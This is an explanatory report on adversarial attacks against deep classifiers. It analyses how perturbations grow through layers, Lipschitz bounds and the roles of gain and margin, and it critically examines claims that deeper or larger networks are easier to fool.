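# Network depth and adversarial attacks: how small perturbations grow through the layers of a deep network

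## Attacks on deep classifiers and three claims about depth

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The change is usually too small to affect how a person would classify the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that each copy looked like its original, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich.

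A deep network passes an input through many layers to produce an answer. A tiny change to the input can become large by the last layer, and some researchers have concluded that deeper or larger networks are less secure. That conclusion combines a claim about what happens inside one network with claims about how different networks compare, and these need separate evidence.

### How a deep classifier computes

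A classifier takes an input, such as an image in the form of a list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. In a deep network, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computing units called neurons sit in layers, and each layer holds a new representation of the input. A neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, writes the whole computation as one repeated step:

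$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_{l+1} = \sigma(W_l z_l + b_l)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The values $z_l$ that one layer passes to the next are its activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour wrong classes.

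In an example from Kent, a network with five classes produces the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1, and the class scoring 2.1 is correct. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, here 1.5. An attacker has to reduce the margin to zero to change the prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie.

Depth is the number of successive layers between input and output. Width is the number of units in a layer (in image networks, the number of channels), and model size is the total number of parameters, meaning weights and biases. Adding layers or widening them increases model size, and many experiments change depth, width and size together. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) studied intrusion detection systems, which flag malicious network traffic, using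 networks with one to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The shallowest network has one hidden layer of 64 units, and the deepest has five, with 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units. With 78 input features, the parameter count rises from about 5,000 to about 153,000. If the deepest network is easier to attack, the cause could be the four extra layers, the very wide middle layer, or the thirtyfold growth in parameters. Kent varied layers and channels separately in some of his networks, which makes those comparisons easier to interpret.

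Layer counts also need careful interpretation because very deep networks usually contain residual connections. These add a block's input to its output, so the block computes only a correction to what it received. ResNets, a family of image classifiers that Kent tested in versions with 18 to 152 layers, are built this way. Each block's input also reaches the next block directly, so a 100-layer ResNet is not equivalent to a plain stack of 100 layers.

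### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$, so the network receives $x + \delta$. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the norm of $\delta$, a measure of its size. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

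A perturbation's L-infinity and L2 sizes can differ a great deal. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels (28 by 28). If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7. If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black to white, both sizes are 1. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

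Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values within the valid range. Much later work instead limits the perturbation's size and looks for the most damaging one within that limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that.

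Papernot and colleagues also ranked attackers by what they know. The strongest has the training data and the network, and the next strongest knows the architecture and weights. Weaker attackers can only gather similar data, send queries and observe the answers, or collect past inputs and outputs. An attacker who knows the architecture and weights is called a white-box attacker, and most of the measurements relevant to depth assume one. This assumption is generous, since an intruder, for example, would not normally have the weights of a firm's intrusion detector. White-box attacks are still a sensible test, because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

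### Why gradients find what noise misses

A white-box attacker can reuse the machinery of training. Training asks how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights to lower it. The attacker holds the weights still, asks how the loss would change if each input value moved slightly, and moves the input to raise it. The answers to the attacker's question form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. (Papernot and colleagues used a close relative, the Jacobian, which lists the derivative of every output with respect to every input value.)

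Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

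Their explanation of why this works so well doesn't require depth. Take a single linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average magnitude $m$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up and the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each one stays fixed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, because roughly half the inputs push the output up and half push it down. If the weights have similar magnitudes, the typical shift from noise is only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The aligned change thus shifts the output about 28 times as far as noise does on an MNIST image, and about 390 times as far on a colour photograph with 150,000 values.

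Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and found that adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on 5% of images. In the same experiment, a linear classifier with no hidden layers was fooled by changes of 0.062. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 and found that a shallow linear-type classifier misclassified 99.9% of attacked digits, while a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

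Researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation extends to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an input to its FGSM counterpart. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and if the linear explanation were exactly right, both points would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the line crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions did. The network is therefore not linear over the distance an attacker covers. The cancellation argument for random noise still holds, because the gradient gives the best initial direction, but a gradient computed at the starting point may become inaccurate before the step ends.

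The natural remedy is to take shorter steps and look again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, PGD, the standard way to do so:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings any step that leaves the budget back inside it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same attack without the random start.

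PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it reached peaks of very similar height. Isolated higher peaks could still exist, but they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD.

### Measuring robustness, and being fooled by the measurement

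Experimental papers mostly report two metrics. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes from correct to wrong.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. For example, a network with 95% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 57%, while one with 80% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 56%. The first is slightly better on robust accuracy but clearly worse on attack success rate. This matters when comparing networks of different depths because their clean accuracies often differ.

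Both numbers also depend on the attack. Robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget, and a weak attack makes any network look robust. The most misleading case is gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the network's gradients are useless to it, even though adversarial inputs still exist nearby. An attacker may get around this by computing the perturbation on another network and applying it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large share of adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

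Masking bears on some of the evidence about depth. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a follow-up to their intrusion-detection study, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) attribute the better resistance of their ReLU networks to masking. The ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs, which blocks part of the gradient on its way back to the network's input. They count this as a built-in defence. But they attacked only with FGSM, BIM and PGD, all of which need gradients, so their results cannot show whether the ReLU networks had fewer adversarial inputs or whether these attacks were just worse at finding them.

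The best-known deliberate defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two opposed parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses weights that keep that loss low on average. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with FGSM, and the error rate of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% (the adversarially trained network was also larger). Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, as expected from the cancellation argument. With PGD as the inner attack, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST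 and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### What "attack surface" means when applied to a network

Papers on depth and security often say that a larger network has a larger attack surface. The phrase comes from software security, and *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 2003 article by Michael Howard. Howard's list of features included open sockets and running services, which an outsider can reach. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. Even security specialists use the phrase loosely. Of the 644 works that Theisen and colleagues reviewed, 71% used it but neither defined it nor cited a definition.

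The term "attack surface" has at least three meanings when applied to neural networks. One is the number of input values an attacker can alter. elShehaby and Matrawy used it this way in 2026 when they wrote that a wider set of traffic features expands the attack surface. Another is the number of parameters. They wrote in 2025 that adding parameters and layers expands the attack surface. In the same papers, they also use the term for the shape of the decision boundary, reasoning that a more convoluted boundary offers more routes across.

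Only the input values fit the engineers' definition of attack surface well. A fifty-layer network has as many input values as a five-layer network that reads the same data. A white-box attacker who perturbs inputs reads the weights but does not change them, so the weights are not entry points in this kind of attack, though they would be for someone who could tamper with the stored model. A convoluted decision boundary is a property of the function the network computes. It may well make the network easier to fool, but that has to be measured, and calling the boundary attack surface makes the effect sound as certain as a count of open sockets.

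### The three claims

The case against depth and size comes down to these statements:

- Growth: adversarial perturbations grow as they pass through a network's layers.
- Depth: deeper networks are therefore easier to fool.
- Size: larger networks give attackers more to exploit.

Kent makes the growth and depth claims. He treats a network as a chaotic system in which nearby starting points drift apart, and he reports such drift inside a trained ResNet. He concludes that "Making models deeper makes them more vulnerable faster than it makes them more accurate." He does not make the size claim; the number of channels hardly mattered in his tests. In both their 2025 and 2026 papers, elShehaby and Matrawy make the depth and size claims for intrusion detection, though in 2025 they found that depth mattered little on MNIST.

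Goodfellow and colleagues objected early on, calling the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided". They argued that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training point and still separates the classes. They acknowledged that ordinary training does not guarantee finding such a function. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about size.

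The weakest step in the depth claim is the inference marked by "therefore". A network's gain is the size of a perturbation at the output divided by its size at the input. To estimate how large a perturbation an input can withstand, Kent divides the distance from the network's output to the nearest tie between classes by the gain. For the five scores above, that distance is about 0.47 in his measure (a Euclidean distance averaged over the number of outputs), so with a gain of 25 the estimate is roughly 0.019. He warns that the estimate is too high, because it uses an average gain and an attacker needs only the worst case.

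If a deeper network has twice the gain, 50, but also separates the classes three times as widely, for a distance of about 1.42, the perturbation grows more, but the input can withstand a larger one, up to about 0.028. Growth alone therefore doesn't determine which network is easier to fool. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten, for example, raises both the gain and the margin tenfold without changing any answer.

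Even if perturbations grow through the layers of two networks, the deeper network does not necessarily have the higher gain. Ten layers that each enlarge a perturbation by 50% multiply it by about 58, while fifty layers that each enlarge it by 5% multiply it by about 11. The direction of the perturbation also matters, since one that raises all five scores equally does not change the answer, however large it is.

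Kent gives an example in which the two measures give different results. Under attacks of equal size, one model's output for two classes moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, while another's moves from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. The first model's output moves three times as far, but only the second model's predicted class changes. Kent thinks the second model is in a sense more robust, since the first may owe its confidence to overfitting, and that the amount of change may be the relevant measure for tasks without hard class boundaries, such as generating images. This report draws the opposite conclusion for classifiers, because a classifier is fooled only when it gives the wrong class. To support the depth claim, an experiment has to show that added layers raise the gain towards a wrong class faster than they raise the margin, or show directly that attacks of the same size succeed more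 often on deeper networks.

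## How layers multiply a perturbation

Each layer of a network transforms the change it receives and passes the result on, so a small perturbation grows by matrix multiplication. The multiplication gives an exact rule for very small perturbations and an upper limit for larger ones, though in practice that limit is usually far above the actual growth.

### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose the activations entering a layer change from $z$ to $z + \delta$. The weighted sums in the layer then change by exactly $W\delta$, since the bias is the same before and after and cancels. A ReLU unit with a positive sum passes its part of the change on, and a unit with a negative sum blocks it. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then turns the change $\delta$ into $DW\delta$, and the matrix $J = DW$ is the layer's Jacobian. With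 the layers numbered from 1 to $L$, the output of the whole network $f$ changes by

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_2 J_1\, \delta$$

In a ReLU network the two sides are equal as long as the perturbation switches no unit on or off. Real attacks switch units, because the line from an input to its FGSM counterpart crosses many of the network's linear regions. The product therefore describes only how the growth starts. The matrices $D$ also depend on the input, so the same network can enlarge a perturbation near one photograph and shrink it near another.

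A matrix can stretch different directions by different amounts. It turns the set of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value, written $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's L2 norm.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest gain it can have between any two inputs. For a weight matrix this is $\|W\|$. For the ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. If one function multiplies distances by at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, the two in sequence multiply them by at most $K_1 K_2$. Applying this layer by layer gives the product bound, which holds for perturbations of any size:

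$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_L\| \cdot \|W_{L-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|$$

Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound in 2013 and applied it to AlexNet. For a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across the image, they used a Fourier transform to split the layer into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and took the largest norm among them. The norms were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these norms is about 790,000, excluding AlexNet's normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability can appear as early as the first layer, and warned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound rules them out.

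### Why growth needs aligned directions

Two small matrices are enough to show how far the product bound can be from the truth:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have a norm of 2, so ten layers that alternate between $A$ and $B$ have a product bound of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But $A$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while $B$ does the reverse, so every pair of layers restores what it received. The true gain after ten layers is 1 in every direction. If all ten layers are copies of $A$, the bound is still 1,024, and this time a perturbation of the first coordinate reaches it. (ReLUs between the layers change none of this as long as both coordinates stay positive.)

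In the alternating network, a perturbation of the first coordinate doubles at layer 1, returns to its original size at layer 2, doubles again at layer 3, and so on. Someone who measured only the odd-numbered layers would find amplification at each one. Large layer norms are therefore not enough for sustained growth. The perturbation must also leave each layer in a direction close to one that the next layer stretches.

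The same reasoning explains why random noise grows less than an adversarial perturbation. An attacker can choose $\delta$ along the direction that the whole product $J_L \cdots J_1$ stretches most, whereas noise spreads its length over all directions. If the product has singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$ for $n$ inputs, the attacker's gain can reach $s_1$, while the typical (root-mean-square) gain of noise is

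$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}{n}}$$

If every layer of a network with 784 inputs, as on MNIST, doubles the same direction and leaves the other 783 unchanged, one layer multiplies the best perturbation by 2 and random noise by about 1.002. Ten layers multiply the best perturbation by 1,024 and noise by about 37. Noise grows too because a small part of it lies along the stretched direction, but the attacker's advantage over noise rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 28. More layers cannot raise it above 28, the square root of 784, which is the advantage an attacker already has with a single linear unit. So depth can widen the gap between attack and noise, but the gap can also be large in a shallow network.

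Szegedy and colleagues compared noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits, and their results fit this account. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, left about half the digits correctly classified, although a person could hardly read them. The researchers counted errors but did not measure growth inside the networks. An adversarial perturbation also pushes the input towards a wrong class, so its greater growth only partly explains why it causes more errors than noise.

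### How loose the bound is in trained networks

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) compares the bound with the behaviour of two trained image classifiers, counting only their convolutional layers. The bound was about 2,500 for AlexNet's five layers and about $9.7 \times 10^{12}$ for GoogLeNet, a deeper network that the paper divides into 21 stages. GoogLeNet's stages have slightly smaller constants on average (a geometric mean of about 4.2, against 4.8 for AlexNet), but its bound is nearly four billion times as large because it is the product of 21 factors rather than five.

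Zou and colleagues then drew a million random pairs of photographs and, for each pair, divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio was about 0.007 for AlexNet and 0.05 for GoogLeNet. The deeper network's largest ratio was about seven times the shallower one's, far less than four billion times.

Random pairs of photographs understate how much AlexNet can amplify an attack, because two random photographs are far apart and differ in no particular direction, while an attacker makes a tiny change in the worst direction. Zou and colleagues also measured something closer to the attacker's case. For each of 500 photographs, they fixed the pattern of active units in AlexNet, multiplied the remaining matrices, and took the largest singular value of the product. The highest of these local gains was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio between random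 pairs. AlexNet's true constant therefore lies between 1.44 and the bound of 2,500, so the bound may be up to about 1,700 times too high, not 340,000 times. Zou and colleagues reported no such local gains for GoogLeNet, so the corresponding figure for the deeper network is unknown.

The local gain also falls quickly as the perturbation grows. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 photographs along the direction that AlexNet stretched most until the network's answer changed, for example from king snake to loggerhead turtle. The required changes were about 1% of the size of the image. At that distance, the gain was far below its value for a tiny step. Still, the chosen direction fooled AlexNet more readily than most of 1,000 random directions did.

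### Where the slack comes from

The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest norm that the product $J_L \cdots J_1$ takes at any input. The product bound replaces the norm of this product with the product of the separate norms. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the two agree only when the pattern of active units after each layer turns the direction that this layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. A pattern of zeros and ones can delete coordinates but can't rotate a vector freely, so the two directions usually stay misaligned.

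They calculated the effect for an idealised case in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other. In wide layers, even the most favourable pattern of active units carries only a fraction $1/\pi$ of one layer's most-stretched direction into the next layer's, so each activation step makes the bound too high by a factor of about 3.14. With five linear layers and four activation steps between them, the bound is roughly 100 times too high. Layers in real networks stretch several directions to a similar degree, so misalignment usually inflates the bound by less than this at each step.

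Scaman and Virmaux also trained small ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two variables. Because the networks had only two inputs, they could search a fine grid and find the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly. Their refined method, SeqLip, looks at each pair of neighbouring layers for the pattern of active units that would amplify a perturbation most.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Near-exact constant |
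|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Between four and ten layers, the product bound rose almost 600-fold, while the constant it bounds rose 2.6-fold. The constant probably rose so little because all the networks learned the same function, whose steepness does not depend on the number of layers used to represent it. With only one network per depth, the differences among the shallower ones mean little.

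Scaman and Virmaux found a similar pattern in convolutional networks trained on MNIST. A grid search is impossible with 784 inputs, so they used a random search to look for the largest gain. Between four layers and ten, the product bound rose from 174 to 4.5 million, while the largest gain they found rose from about 26 to 108. The search probably missed larger gains, so these figures only suggest that the true gain rose about fourfold. They also did not compare the networks' margins, so even a real fourfold rise would not show that the ten-layer network was easier to fool.

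On AlexNet, SeqLip improved a product bound of $3.6 \times 10^7$ only to about $5.5 \times 10^6$. (The product bound differs from Szegedy and colleagues' 790,000 because the two teams used different trained weights.)

The ReLUs add slack to the product bound in a second way. When many units are inactive, two different inputs can produce identical activations. To test how much this matters, Zou and colleagues removed the ReLUs from their trained networks and repeated the comparison of random photographs. The largest ratio rose about twelvefold in AlexNet, to 0.09, and from 0.05 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet. The networks no longer work as classifiers without the ReLUs, but the comparison gives an idea of how much contraction the product bound leaves out, which was far more in GoogLeNet, the deeper network.

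### What newer estimators achieve

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Theorists therefore still use the product of layer norms, which is easy to compute. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), for example, studies what deep ReLU networks can learn when that product has to stay below a limit.

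*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviewed the alternatives and found a trade-off between tightness, computation and guarantees. Methods that sample gradients, such as CLEVER, handle large networks and often come close to the local Lipschitz constant, but they can underestimate it. Methods based on mixed-integer programming, such as LipMIP, compute the constant exactly for ReLU networks on a bounded region but need much more computation.

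Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reduced the computation needed for a guaranteed bound. Their method goes through a network one layer at a time, so its running time grows linearly with depth. It carries forward a matrix that summarises the earlier layers, which preserves information about directions as well as norms. It also considers only a small ball around one input, where many units stay either on or off. The method can therefore rule out combinations of unit states that a global bound must allow for.

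For a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer and five inputs, the product bound was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, about 20 trillion times the gain of 0.0015 at the centre of the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani's guaranteed bound fell towards the smaller figure as the ball shrank. They also compared two MNIST networks of identical shape, one of them trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The penalized network had lower local bounds and failed less often under PGD at every budget they tried. So a tight local estimate can indicate how robust a network is, at least when comparing networks of the same depth. Their tests used small, fully connected networks, with at most 70 layers and 128 units per layer.

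The global product bound does not apply to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their attention layers compare each word's representation with the others by multiplying them together, so the effect of a change depends on how large the representations already are. Luo and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. It has one on any bounded set of inputs, but the available bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the representations.

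### Residual blocks

A residual block computes $x + \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the branch that calculates the correction. If two inputs differ by $\delta$, the direct path carries a difference of exactly $\delta$, and the branch adds a difference of at most $a\|\delta\|$, where $a$ is the branch's Lipschitz constant. The block's gain is therefore at most $1 + a$, and $L$ blocks in sequence satisfy

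$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le (1 + a)^L$$

Luo and colleagues derive both steps as part of a more general result for networks with parallel paths. By this bound alone, residual connections make amplification worse. Fifty plain layers with a constant of 1 each cannot amplify a perturbation, but fifty residual blocks whose branches each have a constant of 1 have a bound of $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

How close a perturbation comes to this bound again depends on direction. With $a = 0.1$ and fifty blocks, the bound is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. A perturbation reaches it only if every branch's contribution points in exactly the same direction as the perturbation. If each contribution is instead at a right angle to the perturbation, the gain per block is $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$, and the perturbation grows by only 28% over fifty blocks. If the contributions point against the perturbation, it shrinks.

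A designer can also limit the growth directly by multiplying each branch by $1/L$. The bound then becomes

$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{L}\right)^L \le e^a$$

which no longer grows without limit as layers are added. With $a = 1$ and fifty blocks, it is about 2.69 instead of $10^{15}$, and with any number of blocks it stays below 2.72. The limit depends on $a$ staying fixed, however. Training can enlarge the weights in the branches and undo the scaling unless something holds them down.

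### Why gain counts only relative to margin

Scaling up the layers raises gain and margin together, just as multiplying the final scores does. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases doubles the first layer's activations, quadruples the second layer's, and multiplies layer $l$'s by $2^l$, because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. The difference between the activations for a clean input and a perturbed one grows by the same factor at each layer. With ten layers, the network's gain rises 1,024-fold.

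All the scores and the margin also rise 1,024-fold. The class with the highest score stays the same for every input, so the smallest perturbation that fools the network is also the same. This holds for a network with biases too, if the bias of layer $l$ is multiplied by $2^l$ while the weights double. Repeatedly halving the weights makes the gain as small as one likes without adding any robustness. The rescaling does not change the relative perturbation, which is the change in a layer's activations divided by the size of the clean activations.

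An attack might still perform differently on the rescaled network. A clean margin of 1.5 becomes 1,536, which makes the usual training loss so close to zero that a computer rounds both the loss and its gradient to exactly zero. FGSM would then fail because of gradient masking.

A guarantee of safety has to combine gain and margin. Let $m$ be the margin at an input and $K$ the network's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of scores by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$. To change the prediction, the correct score has to fall and a rival score has to rise until they meet. The cheapest way to do this is to split the work equally, with each score moving by $m/2$, so the score vector has to travel at least

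$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)^2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

Luo and colleagues derive the same radius in a slightly different way. In the earlier five-class example, the margin is 1.5, so if $K$ is 25, no perturbation with an L2 size below about 0.042 can change the answer. This radius is guaranteed, unlike Kent's estimate from an average gain, but the true radius may be much larger.

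The constant in the formula is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ if $K$ measures the change in the scores by the L-infinity norm, because both scores can then move by the full amount at once. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ can change each of the $n$ input values by up to $\varepsilon$, which allows a perturbation with an L2 size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The safe L-infinity budget is therefore smaller than the L2 radius by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 on MNIST.

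The guarantee becomes useless when a loose bound replaces $K$. Szegedy and colleagues' layer norms for AlexNet, with an assumed and generous margin of 10, give a safe radius of about 0.000009. That is far less than changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step. This result shows only that the product bound cannot certify anything useful about AlexNet, not that the network is that fragile.

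For a small enough perturbation, the first-order rule gives a better estimate of what the attacker needs. If $f_y$ is the correct class's score and $f_j$ a rival's, the smallest perturbation that makes them equal has an L2 size of about

$$\frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x (f_y - f_j)(x)\|_2}$$

and the attacker picks the rival for which this is smallest. The numerator is the lead over that rival, and the denominator is the gain in the one quantity that matters to the prediction, the difference between the two scores. Rescaling the network multiplies both parts by the same factor and cancels.

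A network with higher gain can even be more robust, as the two ten-layer networks built from $A$ and $B$ show. Suppose their two outputs are scores for two classes, and the first class is correct for the input (1, 0.5). The alternating network has a gain of 1 and returns the scores 1 and 0.5, so a perturbation of size 0.35 produces a tie. The network made of ten copies of $A$ has a gain of 1,024 and returns about 1,024 and 0.0005. To fool it, an attacker has to remove almost the whole first coordinate, which takes a perturbation of size about 1. This network would be a poor classifier, since it chooses the first class for nearly every pair of positive numbers. But at this input it is almost three times as hard to fool as the alternating network, because its margin is about 2,000 times as large while its gain is only 1,024 times as large.

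## What theorems say about depth and size

Theorists can rarely calculate the gain and margin of a trained network exactly, so many study networks with random weights, which is how networks start out just before training. Averages over random weights are easy to calculate, even for many layers, and these results bear on the claims about growth and depth. Other theorems, which bear on the claim about size, concern how many parameters any network needs to fit its training data smoothly.

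### The average gain of a random layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected networks in which every weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance $v/N$, where $N$ is the number of units feeding into the layer. In very wide layers, chance differences between units average out, and a few averages describe the whole layer. Physicists use the same approach, called mean-field theory, for large systems of interacting particles. The average that matters for perturbations is

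$$\chi = v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(h)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma'(h)$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at the weighted sum $h$ that a typical unit receives. In layers of equal width, the random weights multiply the squared length of a small perturbation by $v$ on average, and the nonlinear function multiplies it by the average squared slope. So $\chi$ is the average squared gain of one layer, and $L$ layers have an average squared gain of $\chi^L$.

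If $\chi$ is 0.9, fifty layers shrink a typical small perturbation to about 7% of its original size. If $\chi$ is 1.1, they enlarge it about elevenfold, and if $\chi$ is exactly 1, its average size stays the same. Poole and colleagues call networks with $\chi$ below 1 ordered and those with $\chi$ above 1 chaotic. Their simulations of networks with 1,000 units per layer agreed closely with the theory. These networks used tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the growth levels off once the clean and perturbed activations differ as much as those of two unrelated inputs.

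Although an attacker does not choose a perturbation at random, $\chi$ also governs the attacker's gain on a single score. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that the squared gradient is multiplied by about $\chi$ at each layer going back to the input. The L2 norm of a score's gradient is the largest gain any tiny perturbation can have on that score. With $n$ inputs, the attacker's advantage over random noise on a single score is $\sqrt{n}$ at every depth, as it is for a single linear unit.

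Schoenholz and colleagues also trained such networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training worked only when the depth was not much greater than a characteristic depth, beyond which a random network's output no longer reflects how its inputs differ. That depth becomes infinite as $\chi$ approaches 1. A very deep network of this kind is therefore trainable only if it starts close to $\chi = 1$, so most networks in which perturbations explode cannot be trained.

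For the ReLU, the slope is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so $\chi = v/2$. He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, sets $v = 2$, which gives $\chi = 1$. The older LeCun initialisation sets $v = 1$, which gives $\chi = 1/2$. In a ReLU network without biases, this difference only rescales the output, which makes the network neither easier nor harder to fool. A value of $\chi$ above 1 therefore indicates instability in a tanh network but not, by itself, in a ReLU network.

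### Batch normalisation without residual connections

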